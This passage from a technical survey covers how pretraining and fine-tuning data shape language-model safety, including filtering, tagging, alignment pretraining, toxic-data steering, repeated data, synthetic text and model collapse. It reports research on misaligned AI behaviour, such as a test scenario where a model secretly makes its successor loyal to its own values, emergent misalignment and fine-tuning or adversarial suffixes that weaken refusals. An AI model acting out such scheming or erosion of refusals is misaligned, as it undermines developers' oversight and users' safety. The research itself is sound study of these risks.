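In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested several treatments of harmful web text on models with 1.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers scored each document from 0 (safe) to 5, and the team used the higher score to miss fewer unsafe documents. After pretraining, every model received much the same instruction tuning, including examples of refusals, after which the models all looked about equally safe. The team then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems and measured how often they complied with harmful requests, because earlier research had found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

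| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Untreated web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of harmful documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Removing the harmful text made the model somewhat less safe. Maini and colleagues think the model never learned how to respond to unsafe text because its training data contained none. Having less varied training data overall may also have contributed.

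Llama 3.1 8B rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 to explain why their content is harmful. For example, it turned a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation between a parent and a child about racism. The opening of the new version leaves out the city and the year, so rewriting can lose facts as well as add context. The rewriting produced about 100 billion tokens of synthetic text.

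Maini and colleagues turned documents with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. They then had the dialogues rewritten as educational articles, which they call moral education. They say moral education brought the largest gain, but its drop of 5.1 points is the smallest of the three. Each step builds on the previous one, so a different order might have given different figures. The refusals closely resemble the test, so it isn't surprising that they helped.

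Marking keeps the harmful text and labels it. In an early experiment, Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained models of around 100 million parameters on text paired with scores for how well it matched human preferences (*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, 2023). According to Maini and colleagues' summary, these models were less toxic than models that learned the preferences only in fine-tuning.

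Maini and colleagues inserted a special token, or tag, meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in harmful documents. When the model generates text, a procedure called SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations and checks how likely each one is to produce the tag next. It discards the half with the highest probabilities and continues with the most likely of the rest. Adding tagging to the other treatments reduced the attack success rate to 8.4%. The rate was about 30% when the team used tags only in fine-tuning, so the model seems to need them during pretraining. SafeBeam does not protect against someone who has the weights, since they can generate text without it.

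Labels can also record provenance. In *JT-Safe*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining a 35-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens of text labelled with details such as its author, date, source and safety risks. They hoped the model would learn, for example, to treat a claim from a preprint more cautiously than one from a respected journal. Its average score on safety and trustworthiness tests was 1.79% better than a similarly sized Qwen model's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison provides very little evidence about the labels' effect.

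*Deep Ignorance* independently tested some of the *Safety Pretraining* models and found that those filtered for behaviour didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. A prompt containing a few examples of harmful answers could also make the filtered models produce them.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI systems

A model trained on stories about murderous computers may behave like those computers when a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI.

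They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each of which describes a scenario and offers two actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developer's specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The second choice counts as misaligned.

The team trained one model on ordinary data. For another, they filtered out text about AI using keyword lists, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The last two models were trained on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total and were written in forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. In one model's documents, AI systems chose the misaligned action, and in the other's they chose the aligned one. The table shows how often each model made the misaligned choice before any post-training.

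| Model | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% calls for some caution, because the team generated nearly 3,000 aligned documents for each article question, in effect training the model for the test. But the team wrote no documents for the textbook questions, and the rate on those still fell from 40% to 6%. This is good evidence that the model learned something more general than the answers to particular questions.

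The model trained on ordinary data scored fairly close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so it had little preference either way. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that good examples can give a model a preference than that ordinary web text makes models misaligned. However, filtering did help, which is evidence against the idea that removing bad examples can't improve a model's disposition. One possible reason is that a model learns how AI systems behave partly as a matter of fact, from a fairly limited body of text. Writing about scheming computers is much less widespread on the web than rudeness is.

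Adding aligned documents worked much better than filtering, perhaps because these documents often showed an AI system considering the bad action and rejecting it. A model trained without documents about such situations has no example to follow. Doing both gave about the same result as adding aligned documents alone, so a developer may not need to do both.

The benefit also persisted after post-training on more than two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with aligned examples made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. Its average score on seven benchmarks was about four points lower, but the gap was larger on one science test, where it scored 74% compared with 85%. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of these differences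 may be chance.

The main limitation is that the test measured whether the model chose the better of two written options, which is very different from behaving well as an agent with tools, a long task and a reason to cheat. The post-training also left out reinforcement learning, which leading developers now use heavily and which might have a bigger effect on the model's dispositions.

### When such data should enter training

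A developer could add this material from the start or wait until the model has learned the basics of language. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* compared these options using the treatments from *Safety Pretraining*. The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. They added the rewritten text and refusals, with or without tagged harmful text, at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. A last group trained on safe text throughout.

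The best time to add the material depended on how the models generated text. With ordinary sampling, base models were safest when it was added after 20% or 60% of training, and least safe when it was never added. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning of training was usually best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. However, in a test with adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text that a program optimises to make a model comply, SafeBeam worked better when the material was added from 20% or 60%.

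An earlier start also meant more safety material in total, so the experiment doesn't separate timing from quantity. But quantity alone can't explain the results, because the models with the most material weren't always the safest.

Tice and colleagues found that material added late can be very efficient. They trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them documents about aligned AI. After post-training, this model made the misaligned choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen about ten times as many of these documents throughout its training. Before post-training, the late material had the larger effect. A plausible reading of both studies is that recent material has the strongest immediate influence, while the effect of earlier material lasts a little better.

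The small difference helps developers, because adding good examples to a finished base model may take only about 1% more training.

### The case for keeping some toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that toxic text can make a model easier to control later. A language model represents many concepts as directions in its internal activity. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, and a developer who suppresses one concept also disturbs its neighbours. The paper measures this overlap as the entanglement of a concept i,

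E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

A model may give rare concepts directions that overlap more with those of other concepts, which is called entanglement. In a toy experiment, Li and colleagues trained a tiny model with four internal dimensions on 12 patterns. Some overlap was unavoidable because, with N patterns and M dimensions, the highest entanglement score is at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)), or about 0.43 here. Patterns that were rare in the training data had unusually high entanglement, which fell as the team added more examples of them. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained only on clean text will have a poor internal representation of it.

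The team then trained models with a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. When the training data included 4chan, a simple classifier could detect toxic text from the model's internal activity slightly more accurately. To make the models less toxic, the team tried steering, which shifts the internal activity away from the direction associated with toxic text during generation. It also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, for a model trained on clean text and one whose training data was 10% 4chan.

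| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model before steering but less toxic after it. With more than 10% of 4chan data, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the steered clean model.

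The steering figures slightly overstate the 4chan model's advantage, because strong steering reduced its ability to predict ordinary text more than it reduced the clean model's. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean one, since these did about equal damage. On that comparison, the 4chan model is still much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 versus 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 versus 13.3). The DPO result is more convincing, since toxicity fell on both tests and ordinary prediction barely suffered.

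Tice and colleagues saw something similar with misalignment. After post-training, the model that had been trained on extra stories about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary data. They suggest the same explanation, that bad behaviour is easier to train away when the model represents it clearly.

This does not justify leaving instructions for culturing pathogens in the training data, because the aim there is to keep the model ignorant. Li and colleagues want a model that recognises toxic speech well enough to avoid it. Their approach assumes that the developer controls what happens after pretraining. Anyone who downloads the model trained with 4chan data and runs it without steering gets a more toxic model than if the developer had used clean text.

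The result conflicts with the common practice of removing as much toxic text as possible, at least for a company that keeps its weights private. The models were very small, though, and 10% was the best share only for this mix. Other dispositions might work differently. With strong steering, the 4chan model complied with 38.5% of harmful requests that had adversarial suffixes, a fairly modest improvement over the clean model's 46%.

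### Fine-tuning examples with unexpected effects

A small fine-tuning set can also change a model's disposition. Betley and colleagues (2025) showed that training on narrowly unsafe data, such as insecure code, can make a model misaligned much more broadly, beyond writing bad code. They called this emergent misalignment. A filter that looks for text about deception or violence would not be designed to remove such code.

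Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on documents about aligned AI did not prevent emergent misalignment. They regard measures applied after pretraining, such as steering and inoculation prompting, as the best defences so far. Inoculation prompting gives the model an explicit context for the bad examples during fine-tuning, so that it doesn't learn to behave that way everywhere. This is much the same idea as rewriting harmful web text to include an explanation.

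Even ordinary fine-tuning examples can make a model less safe. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two popular instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. They found that a fine-tuned model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but was more likely to comply with both than before.

Their method estimates how far each example pushes a model towards compliance. The team took 100 harmful prompts, each with one answer that complied and one that refused. Subtracting the model's average internal activity on the refusals from its average on the compliant answers gives a compliance direction, v. The score for a training example is

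s = (h_answer − h_prompt) · v

where h_answer is the average activity over the example's answer, and h_prompt is the activity at the end of its prompt, a cheap substitute for the answer the model would have given by itself. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers on one of three safety tests after fine-tuning on Dolly.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 12.8% |
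| 1,000 random examples | 37.0% |
| 1,000 examples with the highest scores | 91.0% |
| 1,000 examples with the lowest scores | 2.0% |
| 10,000 random examples | 79.0% |
| The same 10,000 without the riskiest 20% | 60.0% |

Some of the risky examples aren't entirely innocent, such as one that explains how to fake a fever with a lightbulb and a thermometer to get out of school. Llama Guard, an ordinary safety classifier, was also fairly good at finding risky examples in Dolly, and the 1,000 it ranked as most unsafe raised the rate of harmful answers to 82.5%. But the 1,000 it ranked as safest still raised the rate to 66.8%, so a conventional filter can pass a dataset that seriously weakens a model's refusals.

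The new score is much better at choosing a small safe set than at making a large one safe. Even with the riskiest fifth of the 10,000 Dolly examples removed, fine-tuning made Llama 3 give harmful answers nearly five times as often as before. This filtering worked better with Alpaca, where it cut the rate of harmful answers from 23.8% to 14.3%, close to the rate before fine-tuning.

More aggressive filtering would remove much of what customers want to teach the model. The highest-scoring Dolly examples were mostly brainstorming and open-ended questions with long answers, such as one asking for views on parenting, while the lowest-scoring were mostly classification tasks and questions about a supplied passage. Zhang and colleagues do not resolve how to make fine-tuning data both safe and useful, especially for tasks that need long answers.

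## The shortage of human text and the turn to synthetic data

Rewriting harmful web pages and adding stories about well-behaved AI systems both involve training on text that a model wrote. Developers would probably use a lot of synthetic text even if it didn't improve models' behaviour, because the amount of text they train on has grown much faster than the amount people write. The Olmo team, for example, already had to repeat mathematical web pages in its training data.

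### How much human text is there?

The best-known forecast comes from the research institute Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, originally expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. In a thorough revision, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) moved the date to about 2028. The revised estimate has four steps:

1. Count the pages. The size of Google's index suggests about 250 billion, with a range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.
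2. Convert pages to tokens. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. Multiplying these central values gives some 440 trillion tokens. The published median, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion (95% interval: 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion).
3. Remove the bad text. Experiments with filtering suggest that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss in performance.
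4. Allow for repetition, which stretches what is left by a factor of three to five.

The result is an "effective" stock of around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The limit appears tighter for a developer who mainly wants English. Olmo's cleaned web pool held 8.1 trillion tokens before quality filtering, about 6% of the 130 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for the whole of Common Crawl, in all languages.

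For demand, they averaged two projections. One extends the historical trend, in which the largest training sets grew 2.4-fold a year. The other starts from computing power. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and the most efficient use of computation is about 20 tokens per parameter, so a run with C operations needs

D = √(20C / 6)

tokens. At 5 × 10^28 operations, D is about 400 trillion, close to the whole stock. The median year for reaching that point is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Developers who "overtrain", meaning that they train a smaller model on more text to make it cheaper to run, would get there sooner. Overtraining by a factor of 5 brings the date forward to 2027, and a factor of 100 to 2025.

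Published dataset sizes have grown more slowly than this since the forecast. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so the historical trend implies about 86 trillion by 2026, but Beam was trained on only 23.8 trillion. The leading companies don't publish their figures, which may be closer to the trend.

The forecast date moved from 2024 to 2028 because assumptions about usable data changed, not because anyone found more text. The 2022 forecast assumed that about half of all high-quality data had to come from curated sources such as books and papers. Later research showed that carefully filtered web pages can do better than curated collections, which raised the estimate of usable data fivefold, and that repeating data does little harm at first, which raised it by another factor of two to five. The forecast could easily move again because it depends so much on what counts as usable.

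Other sources of human text are unattractive. Using social media and private messages might bring the total to 3,000 trillion tokens, but this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would seriously violate people's privacy. Paying people to write new text is impractical at this scale. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

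Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, says that public text could run out before 2027 but that data as a whole probably won't run out by 2030. The second forecast relies on images, video and synthetic data to make up for the shortage of text. It's uncertain how much images and video help a model with text, so the forecast depends heavily on synthetic data.

### Websites closing to crawlers

The forecast counts text regardless of whether its owners will let developers use it. Website owners state their wishes in robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages each crawler may visit, but crawlers can ignore it.

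*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) used archived copies to track the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains from 2016 to April 2024. The domains were sources for three public training sets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The table shows the share of tokens from domains that completely barred at least one of the AI developer and web archive crawlers in the study.

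| | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All domains | about 1% | 5–7% |
| Largest domains | under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest | 3% | nearly 45% |

These figures overstate what any one developer lost, since a site that blocked only OpenAI counts in full. Among C4's largest sources, sites with 25.9% of the tokens disallowed OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 13.3% for Common Crawl's and 4.1% for Meta's. Terms of service were stricter than robots.txt, restricting data use on sites with 45–55% of the tokens, though most crawlers don't process those terms.

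Later surveys count sites instead of tokens, so their results aren't directly comparable. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) found that almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular sites had a rule for OpenAI's GPTBot. *State of Web Access 2026*, by the web-scraping company Zyte, found that of 11,100 popular landing pages, 12.7% named an AI crawler in a blocking rule, another 27.2% barred all automated visitors, and 1.8% explicitly welcomed AI. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, by the news media standards body IPTC, reported that 41.3% of the sites surveyed blocked Common Crawl. Such blocking hurts open developers, who depend on Common Crawl more than companies with their own crawlers do.

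Some site owners now enforce their wishes by blocking crawlers. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reported that few sites used services that actively do this. Cloudflare, which provides such a service, has since reported that the share of its customers' sites that GPTBot reached fell from 35.46% to 28.97% in a year, as more customers chose to block it.

Losing 5–7% of tokens makes little difference to a forecast whose range spans a factor of ten. The bigger loss is in quality and freshness. New robots.txt rules don't delete pages from old snapshots, so developers mostly lose recent text. Longpre and colleagues also expect crawls that respect these rules to contain less news and forum discussion and more text from shops and organisations.

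### How often can a developer repeat data?

Repetition is the cheapest way to stretch a dataset. One pass through the data is called an epoch. An influential formula by Muennighoff and colleagues, which *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains, converts repeated data into an equivalent amount of fresh data:

D′ = U + U R*(1 − e^(−(E − 1)/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, E is the number of epochs, and R* is a constant that sets how fast repeats lose their value. D′, the effective amount of data, can't exceed (1 + R*)U however long training lasts. If R* is 14, near the top of the range that Villalobos and colleagues considered, four epochs are worth 3.7 times the original data and forty are worth only 14.1 times. The common advice that about four epochs are nearly as good as fresh text comes from this pattern.

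Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats directly. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs, and trained models of the same sizes once on varying amounts of fresh text. The value of a repeated token is

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

where D is the total number of tokens in the repeated run and U_eq is the amount of fresh text that gives the same loss. Suppose a model reads 10 billion tokens four times and ends up as good as one that read 34 billion fresh tokens once. Then η is (34 − 10) / (40 − 10), or 0.8, so each repeated token was worth four fifths of a fresh one.

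With two epochs, η was between 0.87 and 1.02 in every setting. With eight, it depended on the number of training tokens per parameter. It was about 0.65 at 300 tokens per parameter, but zero or below at 5, which means the repeats were useless or harmful. About a quarter of the repeated runs that could be checked did worse than a single pass over the same text. Muennighoff's formula can't describe those runs, because its D′ never falls below U.

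They define the critical epoch count as the point where η falls to one half, and found that it is roughly

R_c ≈ 2.7 (D/N)^0.24

where N is the number of parameters. Olmo 3 32B had about 172 pretraining tokens per parameter, which gives a critical count of about nine. The team's limit of four to seven repeats looks sensible by that standard. But the formula comes from models about a hundredth of the size, trained on a single source that they repeated in full.

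Larger models tolerate less repetition if the dataset stays the same size. With a billion distinct tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also found that repetition hurts more when a model is large relative to its distinct data, and that each extra epoch hurts more than the last. The problem mostly disappears if the dataset grows with the model. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reached a similar conclusion mathematically for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model.

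Training on one part of the dataset several times before moving on to the next gave much worse results than spreading the repeats out, even when the number of repeats was the same.

These limits apply to pretraining. In fine-tuning on long worked answers, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that extra epochs on a small dataset can work better than the same amount of training on a larger one. A shortage of examples is therefore less of a problem in post-training.

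### Four kinds of synthetic data

Repeating existing text adds no information, so developers who need more generate new text with models. A model's output can contain only what the model learned in training and what is added during generation. Kinds of synthetic data differ mostly in what is added.

**Rewritten web pages** take their facts from the original author. For example, a model could turn the pharmacist's page about bleach and ammonia into questions and answers. Olmo's CraneMath and the explained versions of harmful pages in *Safety Pretraining* were also made by rewriting. The model makes the presentation clearer or more varied, but it also draws on what it has learned about the subject, so it can add a missing explanation or an error. Rewriting helps most when a page has good content in a form that is hard to learn from.

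To produce **text generated from prompts**, the developer gives a model an instruction, such as "write a safety leaflet about cleaning products", but no source document. Tice and colleagues generated news articles and science fiction about AI systems this way. The only new information is in the prompt, which is usually short, and the rest comes from what the model learned in training. Variety is a problem because similar prompts tend to produce similar text.

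Seed documents can add some variety to synthetic data. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes SynthLLM, a system that uses ordinary pretraining documents to create mathematical training data. The method falls between rewriting and free generation, because the document supplies the topic and the model writes the exercise.

**Distillation from a stronger model** trains a student model on a teacher model's answers. Olmo's post-training, for example, used answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The answers give the student new information that comes from the teacher's own training. If the teacher was trained on chemistry papers that weren't in the student's training data, its answers can pass on some of what they contain. Distillation can bring a weaker model closer to a stronger one, but it's hard to see how it could improve the best model.

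One kind of synthetic data is **a model's own solutions, kept after a check**. For example, a model attempts a programming problem many times, a program tests each attempt, and the developer trains on those that pass. The new information comes from the check. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a correct attempt carries −log₂ p bits of information about what works. That is 3 bits at one success in eight and nothing if the model always succeeds, so the best problems are hard but not impossible. Of the four kinds, only this one can take a model beyond both its sources and its teachers, but it is limited to problems that somebody can check. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek R1's reasoning training turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of generated tokens.

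### Comparing synthetic text with web text

How good synthetic text needs to be depends on what it replaces. Developers who still have unused web pages should compare a synthetic token with a fresh one, but once they run out, they should compare it with a token repeated for the eighth or ninth time, which is far easier to beat. A fair test would also count the computation used to generate the synthetic text.

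In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues reviewed experiments on training with synthetic data and found mixed results. In some experiments, repeated training on generated text brought diminishing or negative returns, and in some, performance improved more slowly with scale. Using more diverse text and mixing in human writing reduced these problems. The clearest successes were in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the output. AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data.

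Comparing models at only one size can mislead, because a gain at a small size may disappear as the model and dataset grow. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) and the SynthLLM paper therefore study scaling laws, which describe how performance changes with size. SynthLLM's results support generating more data, but they come from mathematical reasoning and so are weak evidence about text in general.

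Olmo's mix fits this pattern, since it uses synthetic text mainly in mid-training, the stage that focuses on mathematics, code and reasoning. A developer with different goals might do better with a different ratio.

### AI-written text on the web

Developers choose the synthetic data described above and can record which model wrote it. Crawlers also collect unlabelled AI-written text, for which developers have no such record and which perhaps nobody has checked.

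Two measurements of how common AI-written text is on the web differ widely. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on random samples of English-language pages from Common Crawl for the Pew Research Center. *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025) reports on a study by Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools, which ran its own detector on pages its crawler had just found.

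| | Pew | Ahrefs |
|---|---|---|
| When collected | July 2026 | April 2025 |
| Sample | 10,000 pages of any age | 900,000 new pages, one per domain |
| What counts | A score of at least 0.2 out of 1 | Any AI-written content |
| Share of pages | 10% | 74.2% |

Trends over time can't explain the gap, since the lower figure is more recent. In the first half of 2025, around the time of the Ahrefs study, Pew's figure for .com pages was 5.5%.

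Most of the gap comes from the age of the pages and from what counts as AI-written. Many of the pages in Pew's sample are older than ChatGPT, and among those dated after ChatGPT's release, the AI-written share rises to 35%. Ahrefs included pages with only a little AI text. In its sample, 2.5% of pages were entirely AI-written and 25.8% were entirely human. Its breakdown of the mixed pages is ambiguous, but on either reading, between 28% and 39% of all its pages were more than 40% AI-written. Both studies are therefore consistent with AI having written a substantial part of roughly a third of new pages.

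That agreement is weaker than it looks. Pew Research Center notes that only 10% to 15% of pages have a machine-readable publication date, and those pages aren't a random sample. Ahrefs took one page per domain, which gives a tiny new site the same weight as a newspaper. Ahrefs was also about to launch its detector as a product, and Law gives no error rate for it. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and nearly all of those flags must be false alarms. It agreed with a more accurate commercial version on 96% of pages, but most pages are easy to agree on. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

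Other counts also find that AI text is much more common among new pages. Pew cites a study by Dolezal and colleagues that found AI-generated or AI-assisted text in 35% of newly published websites. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that the marketing firm Graphite examined 65,000 web addresses and found that AI-written articles briefly outnumbered human ones in November 2024 and that the two have been roughly equal since.

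The 10% figure better describes a whole new crawl, and the 35% figure better describes the recent text in it. Old snapshots are much cleaner, but they can't teach a model about recent events. The problem also varies by source. In early 2026, Pew's detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. A developer could favour the cleaner domains, but they hold far less text and cover a narrower range of subjects.

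### Governance worries

Even if synthetic data relieves the shortage, it raises several worries about governance:

- **Lost consent trails.** If the pharmacist blocks AI crawlers today, a rewritten copy of her page from an old snapshot can stay in circulation. Unless the developer kept the link to the source, neither of them can find it.
- **Unclear rights.** Synthetic text may come with restrictions from the company whose model wrote it, such as the bans on building competing models that the Data Provenance Initiative found.
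- **Hidden ancestry.** Naming the generator, as the EU's template requires, doesn't help much if the generator's own training data is secret.
- **Dependence on a few generators.** When many developers use the same teacher, they can all inherit the same mistake, and comparing their models with each other won't reveal it.
- **Value drift.** A teacher's answers carry its judgements about what to refuse and whom to trust. If its students then teach other models, those judgements can shift a little at each step without anybody having chosen the result. Tice and colleagues changed a model's choices on purpose and measured the effect, whereas a developer who generates text to teach mathematics may never test for it.

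## Model collapse: what degrades when models train on their own output

A model trained on an earlier model's text learns some of that model's mistakes and adds a few of its own. Over several generations, these mistakes can build up into model collapse, a term researchers use for several kinds of damage that can occur separately.

Most of the debate goes back to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), which describes two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases, the tails of the data. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

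### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace the damage to three kinds of error:

- Statistical approximation error comes from training on a limited sample, which can miss rare cases by chance. This is the main source, and it would vanish with infinitely many samples.
- Functional expressivity error occurs when a model can't represent the true pattern, such as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks.
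- Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may not find the best version of the model even with unlimited data.

A simplified example shows the effect of sampling alone. Suppose a model only records how often each statement appears in M documents, with one statement per document. It then writes M new documents by sampling statements in those proportions, and the next model trains only on the new documents. A statement that appeared once has a probability of 1/M, so the chance that none of the new documents contains it is (1 − 1/M)^M, or about 37% for large M. A lost statement can never return, because the next model gives it a probability of zero. If the process keeps repeating, a single statement eventually fills the whole dataset. Each statement's chance of being the survivor equals its original share of the documents.

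How long this takes depends on what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in a critique called *Position*, note that the expected number of generations until one statement remains is proportional to the dataset's size times its entropy, a measure of variety. They conclude that, because there is so much public text, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

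Rare statements disappear far sooner. In the same toy model, a statement that starts in one document has an 84% chance of disappearing within ten generations, and one that starts in ten documents has an 18% chance. These figures are nearly the same for any large dataset. They illustrate the mechanism but aren't a forecast for real language models, which, unlike a frequency table, can restate a fact in new words or infer it from related facts.

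### Fitting a bell curve to its own samples

Shumailov and colleagues also analyse a model that is just a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The process has three steps:

1. Draw n samples from the original distribution.
2. Estimate the mean and variance from the samples: μ = Σxᵢ / n and σ² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² / (n − 1).
3. Draw n new samples from a bell curve with the estimated mean and variance, throw away the old samples, and return to step 2.

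Throwing away the old samples makes this an example of replacement, in which each model trains only on the latest synthetic data. In the paper's general setup, the data for the next generation follows the mixture

p_next = α p_model + β p_previous + γ p_original

where α, β and γ are the shares that come from the newest model, the previous generation's data and the original data. The mathematical results assume that β and γ are both zero. (*Nature* first printed this condition with the wrong symbols, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) fixed in an *Author Correction*.)

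#### The mean drifts

The average of n samples misses the true mean by a random amount, and the expected square of that error is σ²/n. The next generation treats the wrong mean as the truth and adds an error of its own. Each new error is equally likely to go in either direction, so the expected squares add up:

E[(μ_t − μ_0)²] = t σ_0² / n

With 100 samples per generation and a starting variance of 1, the expected squared drift of the mean after 100 generations is 1, so the mean has typically moved a distance comparable to the original standard deviation. Nothing corrects the drift, because later models are not trained on the original data.

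#### The variance shrinks

The variance behaves less intuitively. Dividing by n − 1 makes each estimate correct on average, so the expected variance is still 1 after 100 generations. But each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a long product of random factors that average 1 usually ends up below 1. For example, a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% gives 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The logarithm of the variance falls by about 1/(n − 1) per generation on average, so the typical variance is

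σ_t² ≈ σ_0² e^(−t/(n − 1))

which is about 0.36 after 100 generations. The variance ends up below its starting value in roughly three quarters of runs, while a few runs with a very large variance keep the average at 1.

This loss of variance makes rare cases much rarer. A variance of 0.36 means a standard deviation of 0.6, so a value that used to be three standard deviations from the mean is now five. The original distribution produces a value at least that extreme about once in 370 samples. The narrower one produces it about once in 1.7 million, even if the mean hasn't moved.

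Average error can suggest that the spread is growing when in most runs it shrinks towards zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) studies a version of this process in which the model already knows the mean and estimates only the variance. As t grows, the probability that the variance is close to zero approaches 1. The expected squared error of the variance is ((1 + 2/n)^t − 1)σ_0⁴, or about 6.2 in the example, and it grows without limit because the variance becomes huge in a few rare runs.

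#### What changes the speed

Larger samples slow both effects. With a million samples per generation, the expected squared drift after 100 generations is 0.0001, and the typical variance has fallen by only 0.01%.

Favouring typical output makes the variance fall faster. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) model this in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* by multiplying the variance by a factor λ below 1 whenever they draw new samples. If λ is 0.9, even the expected variance falls to 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, of its starting value after 100 generations. Developers do something similar when they keep only the best-looking output or use settings that favour likely output. The mean drifts less when λ is below 1, because its steps shrink as the variance falls.

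### The language model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues ran their main test on text with OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, cut into blocks of 64 tokens. For each block, the fine-tuned model then generated the next 64 tokens, producing an artificial dataset the same size as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations, running each experiment five times.

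Fine-tuning on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34. The team then tried two ways of continuing:

- With five epochs of training and no original data after the first generation, the models lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points".
- With ten epochs and a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

The paper doesn't explain how the 20 relates to the earlier 34. The phrase probably describes a 40% increase, from 20 to 28. That would fit the graph in an earlier version of the paper, which Schaeffer and colleagues read as showing that perplexity rises, falls a little and then levels off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

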